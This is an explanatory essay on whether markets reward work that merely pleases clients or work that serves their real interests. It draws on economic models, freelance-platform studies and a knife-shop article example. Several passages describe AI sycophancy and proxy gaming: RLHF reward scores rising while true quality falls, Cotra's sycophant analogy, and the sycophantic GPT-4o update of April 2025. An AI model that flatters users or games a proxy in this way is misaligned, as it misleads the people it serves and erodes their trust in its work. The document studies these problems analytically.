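# Do markets reward AI that satisfies clients or AI that serves their real interests?

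## What is the difference between satisfying a client and serving the client's interests?

Businesses without a writer, a search specialist or a designer on staff buy that work from outside. Some hire a freelancer or an agency, who may use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the job, and others subscribe to an AI model and have it do the work. Client satisfaction is the buyer's approval of the work at delivery, shown by acceptance, payment or a rating. The client's real interests are what the buyer would want from the work if well informed, including the result the buyer was paying for. Work that satisfies the client usually serves those interests too. When the two conflict, the market can reward either one, and sellers and AI developers will tend to produce more of whichever the market rewards.

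### One article over several months

Suppose the owner of an online kitchen knife shop orders a 1,200-word article on sharpening for the shop's website and asks for the phrase "how to sharpen a kitchen knife" in the title. The owner spends two minutes on the finished article, too little time to read it properly, sees clean sentences and the shop's name spelled right, accepts the work and leaves a five-star rating. This is a quick inspection, a judgement made in little time from the deliverable alone, without testing its effects. Further down, the article recommends one sharpening angle for every knife, which is bad advice for half of the shop's stock. After some weeks, the article's position in Google's results settles. After some months, the owner could work out, with effort, whether the article has sold any knives.

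In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) listed six things an AI system could be built to follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Most of them appear in the case of the knife shop owner.

The instruction is the order as written, including its word count and its phrase. A seller can follow it exactly and still fail. Gabriel gives the example of a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The intention behind the order is to bring in people who might buy a knife, and a competent writer would understand that without being told.

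A revealed preference is what the buyer's behaviour suggests the buyer prefers. Approval at delivery is one early piece of such behaviour. Gabriel points out that many different goals fit any observed behaviour equally well. An owner might give five stars because they admired the article, wanted the job off their desk or felt sorry for the writer. Behaviour also gives information only about choices people actually face, and the owner never saw the better article that another writer would have delivered. People also choose badly, for reasons that Gabriel says include addiction and extreme impatience. In a commission like this one, the reason that matters is that the owner did not know about the angle.

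An informed preference is what the owner would choose if rational and in possession of the facts. Such an owner would look mainly at whether more knives were sold. Gabriel treats interests as separate and more objective, as what is in fact best for a person, and values as what an agent morally ought to do. A shop's commercial interests are close to its informed preferences. Values can differ from both, since an article that sold knives by lying to readers might serve the shop very well and still be morally wrong.

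AI users' choices also sometimes differ from their considered preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that efforts to align AI models rely heavily on people's choices, although a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), truthfulness was the value people requested most, yet users sometimes picked the answer with more errors. *Position* (2026), which argues for training AI on people's aspirations and not their flaws, offers an explanation: feedback given in the moment favours the response that feels right to the rater. That is plausible, but a user may have picked the less accurate answer without noticing its errors, which would be grounds for complaint, or may have noticed them and liked something else about the answer more, which would not.

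### Serving the client without overruling the client

Appealing to a client's "real interests" can sound like letting the seller decide what is best for the client. Gabriel concedes part of this worry, since somebody has to correct observed preferences to arrive at informed ones, and observation alone does not supply the correction. For commissioned work, a fairly modest correction is to ask whether the buyer would still take the deal after learning what the seller knows or could easily have found out.

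Suppose the owner could have bought an expert's article for ten times the price but knowingly chose the plain one. That owner got what an informed buyer wanted, and a seller who insisted on the expensive version would have served the shop worse. The wrong angle is different, because an owner who knew about it would not have paid for it. The harm can be worse in search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of making a site easier to find through search engines. Google's *Do you need an SEO?* warns that if a hired specialist creates deceptive content, Google may remove the client's site from its index entirely, and that the client, who paid for the work, remains responsible for it.

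Serving the client also doesn't mean guaranteeing the result. According to the same guidance, nobody can promise first place in Google's results. Competitors publish their own articles and demand for knives changes, so an article's success depends on luck as well as care. The fair standard is the result a buyer could reasonably expect from the work, given what anyone could have known when the seller did it. If a seller, human or AI, sees that an instruction will defeat its own purpose (say, because nobody searches for the owner's chosen phrase), it is enough to tell the owner, who still decides what to do.

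### When the signals arrive

A market signal is anything buyers do that raises or lowers a seller's income. What a signal can reward depends on what the buyer knew when sending it, and the rules of the large freelance marketplaces largely determine when buyers send these signals.

On Fiverr, a buyer has three days after delivery to accept the work, ask for revisions or extend the review by up to five days. If the buyer does nothing, Fiverr completes the order automatically. Under Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*, the client has 14 days to respond, after which the money goes to the freelancer automatically. Upwork treats the client's silence as approval, though the client can still ask for mediation within 30 days of the release.

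Fiverr gives buyers 14 days from completion to leave a public review, or 30 days for programming, SEO and some related marketing services. Buyers rate the quality of the delivery, the experience of working with the freelancer and the value for money, but not whether the work achieved its purpose. They can also leave a private rating within 60 days, which Fiverr uses to measure quality internally and does not show to the freelancer. Upwork asks clients for a rating when they end the contract, or within 14 days if the freelancer ends it. It has dropped its own private rating because clients found two ratings confusing and slow to fill in.

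Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* says a change to a site can take from a few hours to several months to affect search results. It advises waiting a few weeks before judging the effect and adds that some changes have no noticeable effect. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017) reported Maile Ohye of Google as saying that clients who hire a specialist need, in most cases, four months to a year to make the improvements and see a benefit.

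If an owner lets a Fiverr order complete automatically, the order closes on day 3, the public review window on day 17 and the private one on day 63. Ohye's range begins at about day 120. Her figure covers a whole engagement, so a single article may show its effect sooner. An owner who checked the search position in week eight could reflect it in the private rating, though most of the sales would not have happened yet.

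| Signal | When it arrives | What the buyer knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and agreed price | Before the work exists | Samples, past ratings, the quote |
| Acceptance and payment | Up to 3 days after delivery on Fiverr, 14 on Upwork, longer if the buyer extends the review or asks for changes | How the work looks and reads |
| Public rating | Usually within about two weeks of completion; a month for SEO on Fiverr | The same, plus how the seller behaved |
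| Private rating | Up to 60 days after completion on Fiverr | Possibly an early search position |
| Repeat purchase or referral | When the next need comes up | Any results the buyer has measured and traced to the work |
| Renewal or cancellation of a subscription | Monthly or yearly | Everything noticed since the last renewal |

The later signals can reflect more knowledge, but only if the buyer looks for it. An owner who never opens the sales figures knows no more in month six than on the first afternoon. Economists call a product an experience good if buyers learn its quality by using it, and a credence good if they may be unable to judge it even then. The sharpening article could be either, depending on whether the owner checks the figures.

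A buyer may be able to make up for weak signals by planning ahead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who deals repeatedly with an algorithm that maximises engagement. If engagement rises in proportion to the user's true reward, maximising it also serves the user. If the user's actions do not reflect those true interests, the user's reflective side has to look far enough ahead for steering the algorithm to be worth the effort. The knife shop faces a similar choice. Tracing sales to an article takes an evening's work and helps the shop choose a better writer next time, but a shop that buys one article a year may reasonably decide not to do it.

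### Proxies and training on approval

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. The star rating is a proxy for the article's worth to the shop. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises strongly for the proxy.

An imperfect proxy can still be useful. Suppose that approval is the sum of an article's worth and its surface polish, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal spread. Then an article that scores two points above average on approval will, on average, be one point above average in worth. A shop that chooses by approval gets half the gain it appears to get, which is still better than choosing at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this mild disappointment regressional Goodhart, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and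 contrasts it with extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. Clean prose used to be some evidence of care, since careless writers seldom managed it, but a language model writes clean prose whether or not the facts are right. The classification also includes adversarial Goodhart, in which sellers learn what the buyer looks at and supply exactly that.

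Developers of AI models optimise directly for approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how they do this with the method in its title, known as RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. The method assumes that what paid raters like in a controlled setting matches what later users want. In the typical failure Lambert describes, the true objective improves and then gets worse as optimisation continues, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The early improvement deserves as much attention as the later decline, because training on preferences has made chatbots better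 to use and improved their mathematics and coding.

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cotra's 2021 *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* uses the word in a story about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it based on a work trial. The sycophants are applicants who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Even a long trial does not expose them, because the child cannot tell good management from bad. A shop owner can check references and sales figures, but during the two-minute inspection has some of the same difficulty judging quality.

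Doing as the client asks is not sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires all three of these conditions: a cue from the user, a shift by the model towards that cue, and a resulting loss of quality by some standard such as accuracy. If the owner asks for a friendlier tone and gets one, the third condition is not met. If the owner says that one angle surely suits every knife and the model drops its correct advice, all three are met. The sharpening article as first delivered met none of them. It was wrong in parts the owner did not check, but it flattered nobody, so a count of sycophantic answers would not include it.

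### Three ways demand reaches the models

Buyers influence AI through the outputs they accept, the products they keep paying for, and the data that companies train on. These channels work at different speeds and involve different people.

Acceptance of outputs happens fastest. The shop accepts the article, and the freelancer gets paid and keeps using the model that produced it. The model's developer may never learn of the commission. A buyer who uses a chatbot directly also accepts and rejects drafts, many times an hour and mostly at a glance.

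Continued payment is a slower signal and could reflect more of a product's effects. A shop that tracked its sales might drop a writing tool after six months of articles that nobody read. But renewal also depends on price, habit and the effort of switching. Each decision also covers hundreds of outputs, so a developer who loses a customer learns little about which fault caused it.

Training data has the most direct effect on how a model behaves, and the people who supply it are often not customers. Lambert asks how far developers can get by optimising for the judgements of data contractors when other people will use the model. One remedy is implicit feedback from users, such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or typing an angry message. This brings real customers into the data, but it records their immediate reactions, long before they can see how the answer worked out for them.

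The channels can conflict. Raters may favour long, confident answers that paying customers eventually find tiresome, in which case lost subscriptions would push the developer to change the training data. That correction depends on customers noticing the fault. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, users could see the fault in the chat window, but a wrong sharpening angle is much harder to notice.

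### What would count as evidence

High ratings for AI work don't help determine whether markets reward satisfying clients or serving their interests, since buyers would give them both to good work and to work that only looks good. The useful cases are those where the work looks better or worse than its results.

If markets reward satisfaction, sellers who make their work look better should earn more even when its effects stay the same or get worse, and a hidden fault should not reduce their earnings while it stays hidden. Work that performs better later but looks no better at delivery should bring its makers more repeat business, higher prices or fewer cancellations if markets reward serving clients' real interests. A clean test would give similar buyers two articles, one more polished and one that sells more knives, and track their spending for a year.

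A mixed answer is also possible. Supporting it would require evidence that the same kind of work earns different amounts depending on whether buyers measure results, how soon the results appear and whether buyers expect to purchase again. Evidence from one channel does not automatically apply to another. For example, an experiment in which paid raters prefer a flattering answer is relevant to training data, but it doesn't show whether a shop will renew its subscription.

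## When does a market reward quality that buyers cannot see?

A market can reward only the qualities that buyers discover, and some take much longer to discover than others. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only after buying. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Many of these are expert services, in which the seller also tells the buyer what needs doing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after paying, because the expert may have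 done unnecessary work or charged for work never done.

Nelson's distinction was between qualities of a brand, and a single piece of commissioned work usually has qualities of every kind.

| Work | Visible at delivery (search) | Visible after use (experience) | Possibly never visible (credence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Tone, spelling, length, the requested phrase | Visits, and sales if the shop tracks them | Whether the sharpening advice is right |
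| SEO campaign | The list of changes made to the site | Search position and traffic some months later | Whether the campaign caused the rise, and whether the site needed all of the work |
| Logo | Whether the owner likes it, whether it is legible when small | Customers' comments | Whether another logo would have brought in more customers |

The buyer of commissioned work hires the seller before the work exists, so even the search qualities become visible only at delivery. Which column a quality belongs in also depends on the buyer. A shop owner who knows knives will spot the wrong angle at once, and a large retailer can change half of its pages and compare them with the other half. For most small buyers, the qualities that matter most are in the two right-hand columns.

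### The lemons problem

If buyers can't tell good work from bad, both have to sell at the same price. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that this can destroy a market in which every trade would have been worthwhile. Its example was used cars, but the same numbers, scaled up, work for articles.

Suppose the cost of writing an article is spread evenly from $0 to $200 across writers, costlier articles are better, and a shop values each article at one and a half times what it cost to write. With full information, every article would sell, for an average gain of $50. But suppose the shops can't tell the articles apart. At a price of $200, every writer would sell, but the average article cost $100 to write and is worth $150 to a shop, so no shop will pay $200. At $150, the writers with costs above $150 drop out. The average cost falls to $75 and the average worth to $112.50, which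 is still less than the price. At any price p up to $200, the average article on offer costs p/2 to write and is worth 0.75p to a shop, so nobody buys.

Real markets for articles haven't collapsed, perhaps because they differ from the model. All the articles would sell if each were worth more than twice its cost, because the average article would then be worth more than its price. A minimum standard would also prevent collapse. If a marketplace kept out every writer whose article cost less than about $67, the average remaining article would be worth $200 to a shop, so even the best writers could stay. The model also assumes that sellers can't change their quality and that buyers never learn who sold them what. Akerlof lists institutions that relax the second assumption, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying again.

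Akerlof also argues that when buyers judge sellers by the average of a group, most of the return on good work goes to the group, and this point holds up better outside his model. If shops form a single opinion of all AI-written articles, a seller who checks every fact pays the whole cost of checking but gets a tiny share of the benefit.

### Paying for what shows

Most buyers can see some of the quality, though, which creates a different problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in 1991 for workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. George Baker's 2002 work on distorted performance measures gives a simple way to calculate the loss.

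Suppose a writer puts effort x into polish and y into substance. A quick inspection gives the article a score of 3x + y, but its true value to the shop is x + 3y. The effort costs the writer (x² + y²)/2 dollars, and the writer earns one dollar per point of score. One more unit of polish earns $3 and costs about x dollars, so the writer stops at x = 3 and, by the same reasoning, at y = 1. This effort costs the writer $5 and produces an article worth $6 to the shop. Effort of x = 1 and y = 3 would also have cost $5, but would have produced an article worth $10.

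If we draw the score and the value as arrows pointing to (3, 1) and (1, 3), the ratio of 6 to 10 is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, so that paying for the score loses nothing, and 0 when they are at right angles, so that paying for it produces nothing of value. It can also be negative, for example if a writer can raise the score by repeating a search phrase so often that readers leave.

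The buyer can limit the damage by paying less per point, which reduces wasted effort but doesn't redirect the rest. At 60 cents a point, the article is worth $3.60 and costs the writer $1.80 in effort, leaving a surplus of $1.80 to share. That is more than the $1 surplus at a dollar a point, but far less than the $5 they would have if the score matched what the buyer values.

In this example, polishing an article doesn't make it harder to get the facts right, but Holmström and Milgrom were especially concerned with tasks that compete for the same hours. If the cost instead depends on total effort, as (x + y)²/2, the writer puts three units into polish and none into substance, and the article is worth $3 when it could have been worth $9. A flat fee might then work better than paying for the score, if the writer has enough professional pride to do a decent job anyway. The model leaves out pride,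 as well as buyers who read closely enough to change the weights in the score. The 2026 paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes the AI version of this problem and notes that these economic models show how optimising a measurable proxy can lead an agent away from what its principal, the person it works for, really wants.

### Proxies that leave something out

In the example above, the score gave at least a little weight to substance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when the score omits some things entirely. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a fixed objective that includes only some of them. The machine keeps increasing its score on that objective with limited resources.

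Their illustration is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The system keeps shifting them because its own objective can still rise. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

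The general theorem is harsher. If two conditions hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains.

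A single article doesn't satisfy the second condition well. Its accuracy can fall only so far, and the shop's loss is usually limited to the fee and some annoyed customers. The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, but checking a fact sometimes makes a sentence clearer. And the theorem describes the end of an optimisation process, while a freelancer with a deadline stops much earlier. I therefore think it is a reason to worry about sustained optimisation against one score, for example in training a model, and much less about a single commission.

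Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility rises if the person regularly updates the objective to cover whatever matters most at that point, provided the machine wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly between updates. But the person in their model sees the full state of the world before each update. A shop owner who doesn't know that accuracy has dropped has no reason to add it to the brief.

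A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a step on the way to the goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal gives a large reward, M, followed by a long spell in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives M/20 for every period spent in an intermediate state, whose true reward is −1. The policy with the highest average proxy reward stays in the intermediate state forever. For the knife shop, a high search ranking is like that intermediate state. A specialist who earns a monthly fee for rankings has a reason to keep the shop at the top of the results for search phrases that never lead to a sale.

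### When honesty pays

A seller who skimps on quality today may lose business later. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this threat alone is enough to make sellers keep their promises, assuming that no court enforces those promises and that sellers care only about money.

Suppose a writer can save c by skipping the fact-checking on one job. The client finds out with probability q and, if so, never returns. Each future job would earn the writer a profit of r, and the writer values a profit one job later at a fraction d of the same profit now. The future business is then worth dr + d²r + d³r and so on, which adds up to dr/(1 − d). Honesty pays if

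c ≤ qdr/(1 − d).

With c = $50, r = $20 and d = 0.8, the future business is worth $80, so the writer stays honest only if the chance of detection is at least 0.625. With d = 0.95, that business is worth $380, and a chance of about 0.13 is enough. If d is below about 0.71, the future business is worth less than $50, and the writer gains by skimping even when the client is certain to find out.

The value of d reflects the writer's patience, the chance that the client will need another article, and the likely wait until then. A shop that buys one article a year therefore gives the writer much less reason to be careful than a magazine that buys one a week, even if their editors are equally observant.

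Profit matters as much as detection. If competition drives the price down to the cost of good work, r is zero and skimping is always more profitable. Klein and Leffler reached this result even though all buyers in their model learn of any cheating immediately. Honest work requires a price above cost, so that the seller has something to lose. Shapiro (1980) showed in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* that this premium must equal the saving from skimping, times the interest rate per job, divided by the chance of detection. A d of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25%, so a saving of $50 requires a premium of $12.50 per job if detection is certain and $125 if the chance is one in ten.

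Delay also raises the premium. If the client always discovers skimping, but only after three jobs, the writer can skimp on all three, and Shapiro's formula then requires about $48 per job. His *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) concludes more generally that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay.

These premiums don't necessarily make sellers rich, because new sellers in the 1980 model must sell at the price of minimum-quality goods until they have proved themselves. The later premiums repay that loss. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), keeps this feature. A minimum standard lowers the premium by limiting how much a seller can save by skimping. If a standard cut the saving in the example from $50 to $20, the required chance of detection would fall from 0.625 to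 0.25 (again with d = 0.8). But buyers who wanted something cheap and basic could no longer get it.

Klein and Leffler also assume that a seller caught cheating can't start again under a new name. Online, a new account may take minutes to open, though it starts without a rating. They also assume that buyers share information perfectly, but a freelancer's clients mostly share star ratings, which carry little information when nearly every freelancer has close to five stars.

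Reputation can reward quality even when buyers are poor judges of it. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) argues that sellers of better goods end up with more customers even if buyers judge imperfectly after use, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. For an article, this requires clients' dissatisfaction to be at least somewhat related to the article's effects, because if clients leave over its tone, reputation rewards tone instead.

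Repeat business can also reward dishonesty when the seller diagnoses the problem. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models dishonest experts who sell a minor treatment for a serious problem. A mechanic might replace the wiring in a car that needs a new engine. The customer accepts because the repair is cheap, and returns when it fails because finding another mechanic takes more effort. The mechanic then sells the engine as well. An SEO specialist could do the same by rewriting page titles on a site that needs rebuilding. The result depends on customers finding it easier to return than to search, so the incentive weakens if they resent the failed repair enough to go elsewhere.

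### Why competitors may leave a hidden flaw alone

A seller who does careful work can tell buyers what its rivals are hiding, but *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed that this strategy can fail when some buyers don't think about the hidden part at all. The paper cites a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the printer. If all buyers were rational, they would hardly need to be told, since they would assume the worst about anything a seller kept quiet.

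Their example is a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. One hotel charges $80 and earns another $20 from guests who don't think in advance about parking and phone charges. A second hotel charges $100, includes parking and phone calls, and advertises that the first hotel makes up its low price with these charges. A guest who sees the advertisement can avoid the charges with $10 worth of inconvenience. The first hotel's room then costs that guest $90 in total, so the guest still chooses it. The advertisement helps the guest and costs the first hotel money, but it brings the second hotel no customers, so neither hotel has a reason to run it.

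Gabaix and Laibson studied hidden prices, and their argument applies to a hidden flaw only if the buyer can work around it cheaply. Suppose a checked article costs $100 and an unchecked one $80. If a warned shop owner can verify the sharpening angles for $10 worth of time, the owner buys the unchecked article, and the careful writer has paid for the warning without gaining a customer. If verifying them would cost $30, the unchecked article comes to $110 and the owner switches to the careful writer. So the argument explains why flaws survive when an informed buyer can fix them easily. A careful rival gains most by exposing flaws that buyers can't fix, as long as buyers believe the warning. Buyers of credence goods may not, since a dishonest rival could make the same claim.

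Competition can also improve quality without anyone educating the buyers. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models sellers who compete at a fixed price while buyers see only a noisy signal of each seller's quality. In the most efficient outcome, the buyer takes the offer with the best signal, sometimes only if it passes a threshold. With more rivals, a seller who skimps is less likely to have the best signal, so skimping becomes less attractive. Depending on how strong the competition is, adding sellers either raises quality or lets buyers accept offers more readily at the same quality.

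All of this depends on the signal responding to quality. In Wolitzky's model, no trade takes place, however many sellers there are, if even the best signals respond too weakly compared with what sellers save by skimping. The result of a shop owner's two-minute inspection depends heavily on tone and hardly at all on sharpening angles, so more competition among writers should improve the tone.

### What cheap AI changes

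AI has made polish much cheaper. In the multitask example, suppose the cost of polish falls to a tenth of what it was while the cost of substance stays the same. The writer now chooses 30 units of polish and still only 1 of substance, and the score rises from 10 to 91. There is a limit to how clean an article can be, so if polish beyond three units adds nothing, the article is still worth $6 to the shop, even though the buyer sees a score nine times as high. If every unit of polish kept adding the same value, the article would be worth $33.

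The outcome looks better for buyers if AI also lowers the cost of substance. If both costs fall tenfold, the writer chooses (30, 10), and the article is worth $60, still 60% of what the same effort could have produced. Lower production costs also make Akerlof's collapse less likely, because an article worth $100 that costs $2 to make is far above the threshold at which trade breaks down. Buyers may get a good deal on average, even though no seller has a reason to do the last part of the work, which buyers can't see.

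Cheap AI also increases the number of offers. Section 1's example, in which approval is the sum of worth and polish and both have equal spreads, gives a rough idea of the effect. A shop that picks the best-looking of ten articles gets one about 1.1 standard deviations above average in worth. Picking from a hundred raises this to about 1.8. But if some sellers use AI for polish and others don't, the spread of polish may increase. If it doubles, the best-looking of a hundred articles is only about 1.1 standard deviations above average in worth, the same as the best-looking of ten before. If every seller used AI equally well, the spread of polish would shrink, and the differences buyers could still see would reflect worth more closely.

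Looking at more offers takes time too. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models this as pollution, a burden on every buyer that grows with the volume of AI content. In the baseline simulation, the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4% to 48.2% after AI arrives, and total welfare more than triples. When the simulated buyers are more sensitive to pollution, welfare rises with AI volume at first and then falls.

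I would not use these figures as forecasts. Zhang and Zhang assume that AI costs 5% as much as human work and can reach at most 65% of its quality, and they tuned the simulation so that some human creators would survive. They report that the average price falls by 72.3%, but the prices and market shares in their table imply a fall of about 42%. Buyers in the model also know the quality of what they choose, so it is a model of crowding and provides little evidence about hidden flaws.

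The cost of checking may matter most because it directly affects the chance of detection. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an article contains an error that would cost the shop $150. The expected loss is $45, so a $100 expert review isn't worth buying. A $5 AI check that catches 70% of such errors prevents $31.50 of that loss on average. It also raises the chance of detection to 0.7, above the 0.625 that kept the writer honest in the earlier example. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model, where more precise AI signals of a worker's ability and effort let the employer reward actual effort.

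That model's basic version assumes that the worker can't manipulate the signals, and an extension relies on penalties to deter manipulation. But a freelancer can run the same checker before delivery and fix only what it flags. This is fine for a wrong angle, since the shop gets a correct article, but sellers also learn which errors the checker misses. If the same model writes and checks the article, it may miss its own mistakes. A check of the text also can't show whether the article will sell any knives, so the shop still has to wait and look at its sales.

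## What do buyers of freelance writing reward?

Freelance platforms record most of what their clients see and choose, so they are a good place to study how buyers choose. If the knife shop ordered its article through Freelancer.com, one of the largest of these platforms, it would first post a job description and a budget range. Freelancers would reply with a price, called a bid, and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The platform would rank these applications, mostly by the freelancers' past work and reviews. The shop could privately message a few applicants before making an offer, and the chosen freelancer would have 46 hours to accept. The shop would then pay through the platform, often in instalments called milestones, and the two sides would rate each other.

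*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analysed about 61,000 small coding jobs that clients posted on the site between 2021 and 2024. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. Nearly all applications came from freelancers who had never worked for that client.

| Step | What the client sees | What the client can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to hire | Bid, proposal, star rating, reviews, completion rate, country | How long the proposal took, and whether AI wrote it |
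| Private messages | The applicant's answers | Who or what wrote the answers |
| Milestone payment | The delivered work | Errors the client doesn't recognise, and the work's effects |
| Rating | The same work, plus how the freelancer behaved | Most of the effects |

Clients usually didn't choose the cheapest offer. Before ChatGPT, the lowest bidder won 24% of the jobs that clients awarded. That share later fell to 16%, but some fall was likely anyway because there were twice as many bidders.

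### What a tailored proposal was worth

Among other things, clients paid extra for a proposal written for their job. Galdin and Silbert had an AI model grade proposals on nine questions. Five asked whether the freelancer had engaged with the particular job, for example by reading the details and understanding the goal. These five counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if the freelancer had copied it almost unchanged from an earlier one. The other four covered general merits such as clear English, a professional tone and relevant experience.

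Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on this scale improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average winning bid was $113. The scale's questions about the particular job accounted for this effect. Clients showed no measurable willingness to pay for general merits such as good English.

The preference made sense, because freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and also did better once hired. The average application took only a minute and a half, and most applicants spent less than that. Among hired freelancers, each extra point on the 18-point tailoring scale was associated with a chance about 1.7 percentage points higher of completing the job with a five-star rating. Economists call such a proposal a signal, following Michael Spence's work in the 1970s. Clients can infer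 something about a worker's ability from it because capable workers need less effort to produce it. However, this measure of success reflects the client's own approval, and nobody checked whether the code went on to work well.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote a tailored proposal with one click. Its proposals scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. By spring 2024, clients valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring at only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the job with a five-star rating. The time a freelancer spent on the application, which clients can't see, still predicted this.

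Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million bids on web-programming and internet-marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by keyword overlap between the proposal and the job post. Only freelancers on certain paid plans had the tool, which allowed a comparison with those who didn't. Using it raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Most users edited the result very little, and they sent over three quarters of the AI-assisted proposals within a minute of clicking the button.

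This helped the freelancers surprisingly little. Access to the tool may have raised their chance of a reply from the client by about 5%, but that estimate didn't hold up under the study's robustness checks. Across the market, the link between tailoring and replies weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The weakening began in the first month and was about 51% among clients who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch and 29% among the others.

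Tailoring had been a useful proxy for these clients until sellers learned to produce it with little effort. Clients then largely stopped rewarding it, but they couldn't tell exactly which proposals to discount. The link between tailoring and replies fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. A freelancer who still read every job post and wrote every proposal personally therefore lost part of the reward for doing so. This is a small-scale example of Akerlof's point about group averages.

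### Who gets hired when proposals stop working

Galdin and Silbert estimated how losing this information affects hiring by modeling the market before ChatGPT and then removing the proposals from the model. Clients in the simulation choose by price and a few visible facts, such as country and reputation. The most able fifth of freelancers get hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tend to have somewhat higher costs, which puts them at a disadvantage when clients choose mainly by price. The visible facts don't help much because they explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

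In the simulation, clients' total benefit rises by a little under 1%, because average pay falls by 5%, which more than makes up for the weaker work. A market can therefore become worse at rewarding good workers while its buyers, on average, do as well as before.

The simulation removes proposals completely and changes nothing else. It infers ability from freelancers' bids and effort, not from tests of their work. In the real market, clients had other information to use. Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring, job completion, bids or pay in the five months after the launch. Clients gave more weight to reputation, and the link between reputation and replies became 22% stronger. This may have kept the market working while putting newcomers at some disadvantage. Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 for *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026). They found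 that people who learn a new skill with AI have trouble proving it to clients.

Both studies of Freelancer.com are about job applications, not finished work, and neither covers writing jobs. Clients use a cover letter only as evidence about the applicant, so it becomes worthless to them once anyone can produce one in a second. But an article can help sell a client's products even if it took a second to write. Clients who learned to ignore AI-written proposals could therefore be right to accept AI-written articles, or they could be accepting bad ones.

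### Why nearly everyone has five stars

If clients now rely more on reputation, it matters what the ratings measure. Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large, unnamed online labour market in *Reputation Inflation* (2020). Between 2007 and 2016, the share of contracts with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85%, and the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85.

Ratings could have risen because freelancers improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with other evidence of how satisfied clients were. They trained a model on early written reviews to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The later reviews were warmer, but the model's predicted ratings rose less than half as much as the actual ratings. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

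For a while the platform also privately asked clients whether they would hire the freelancer again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", though fewer than 4% of clients publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% still gave four stars or more.

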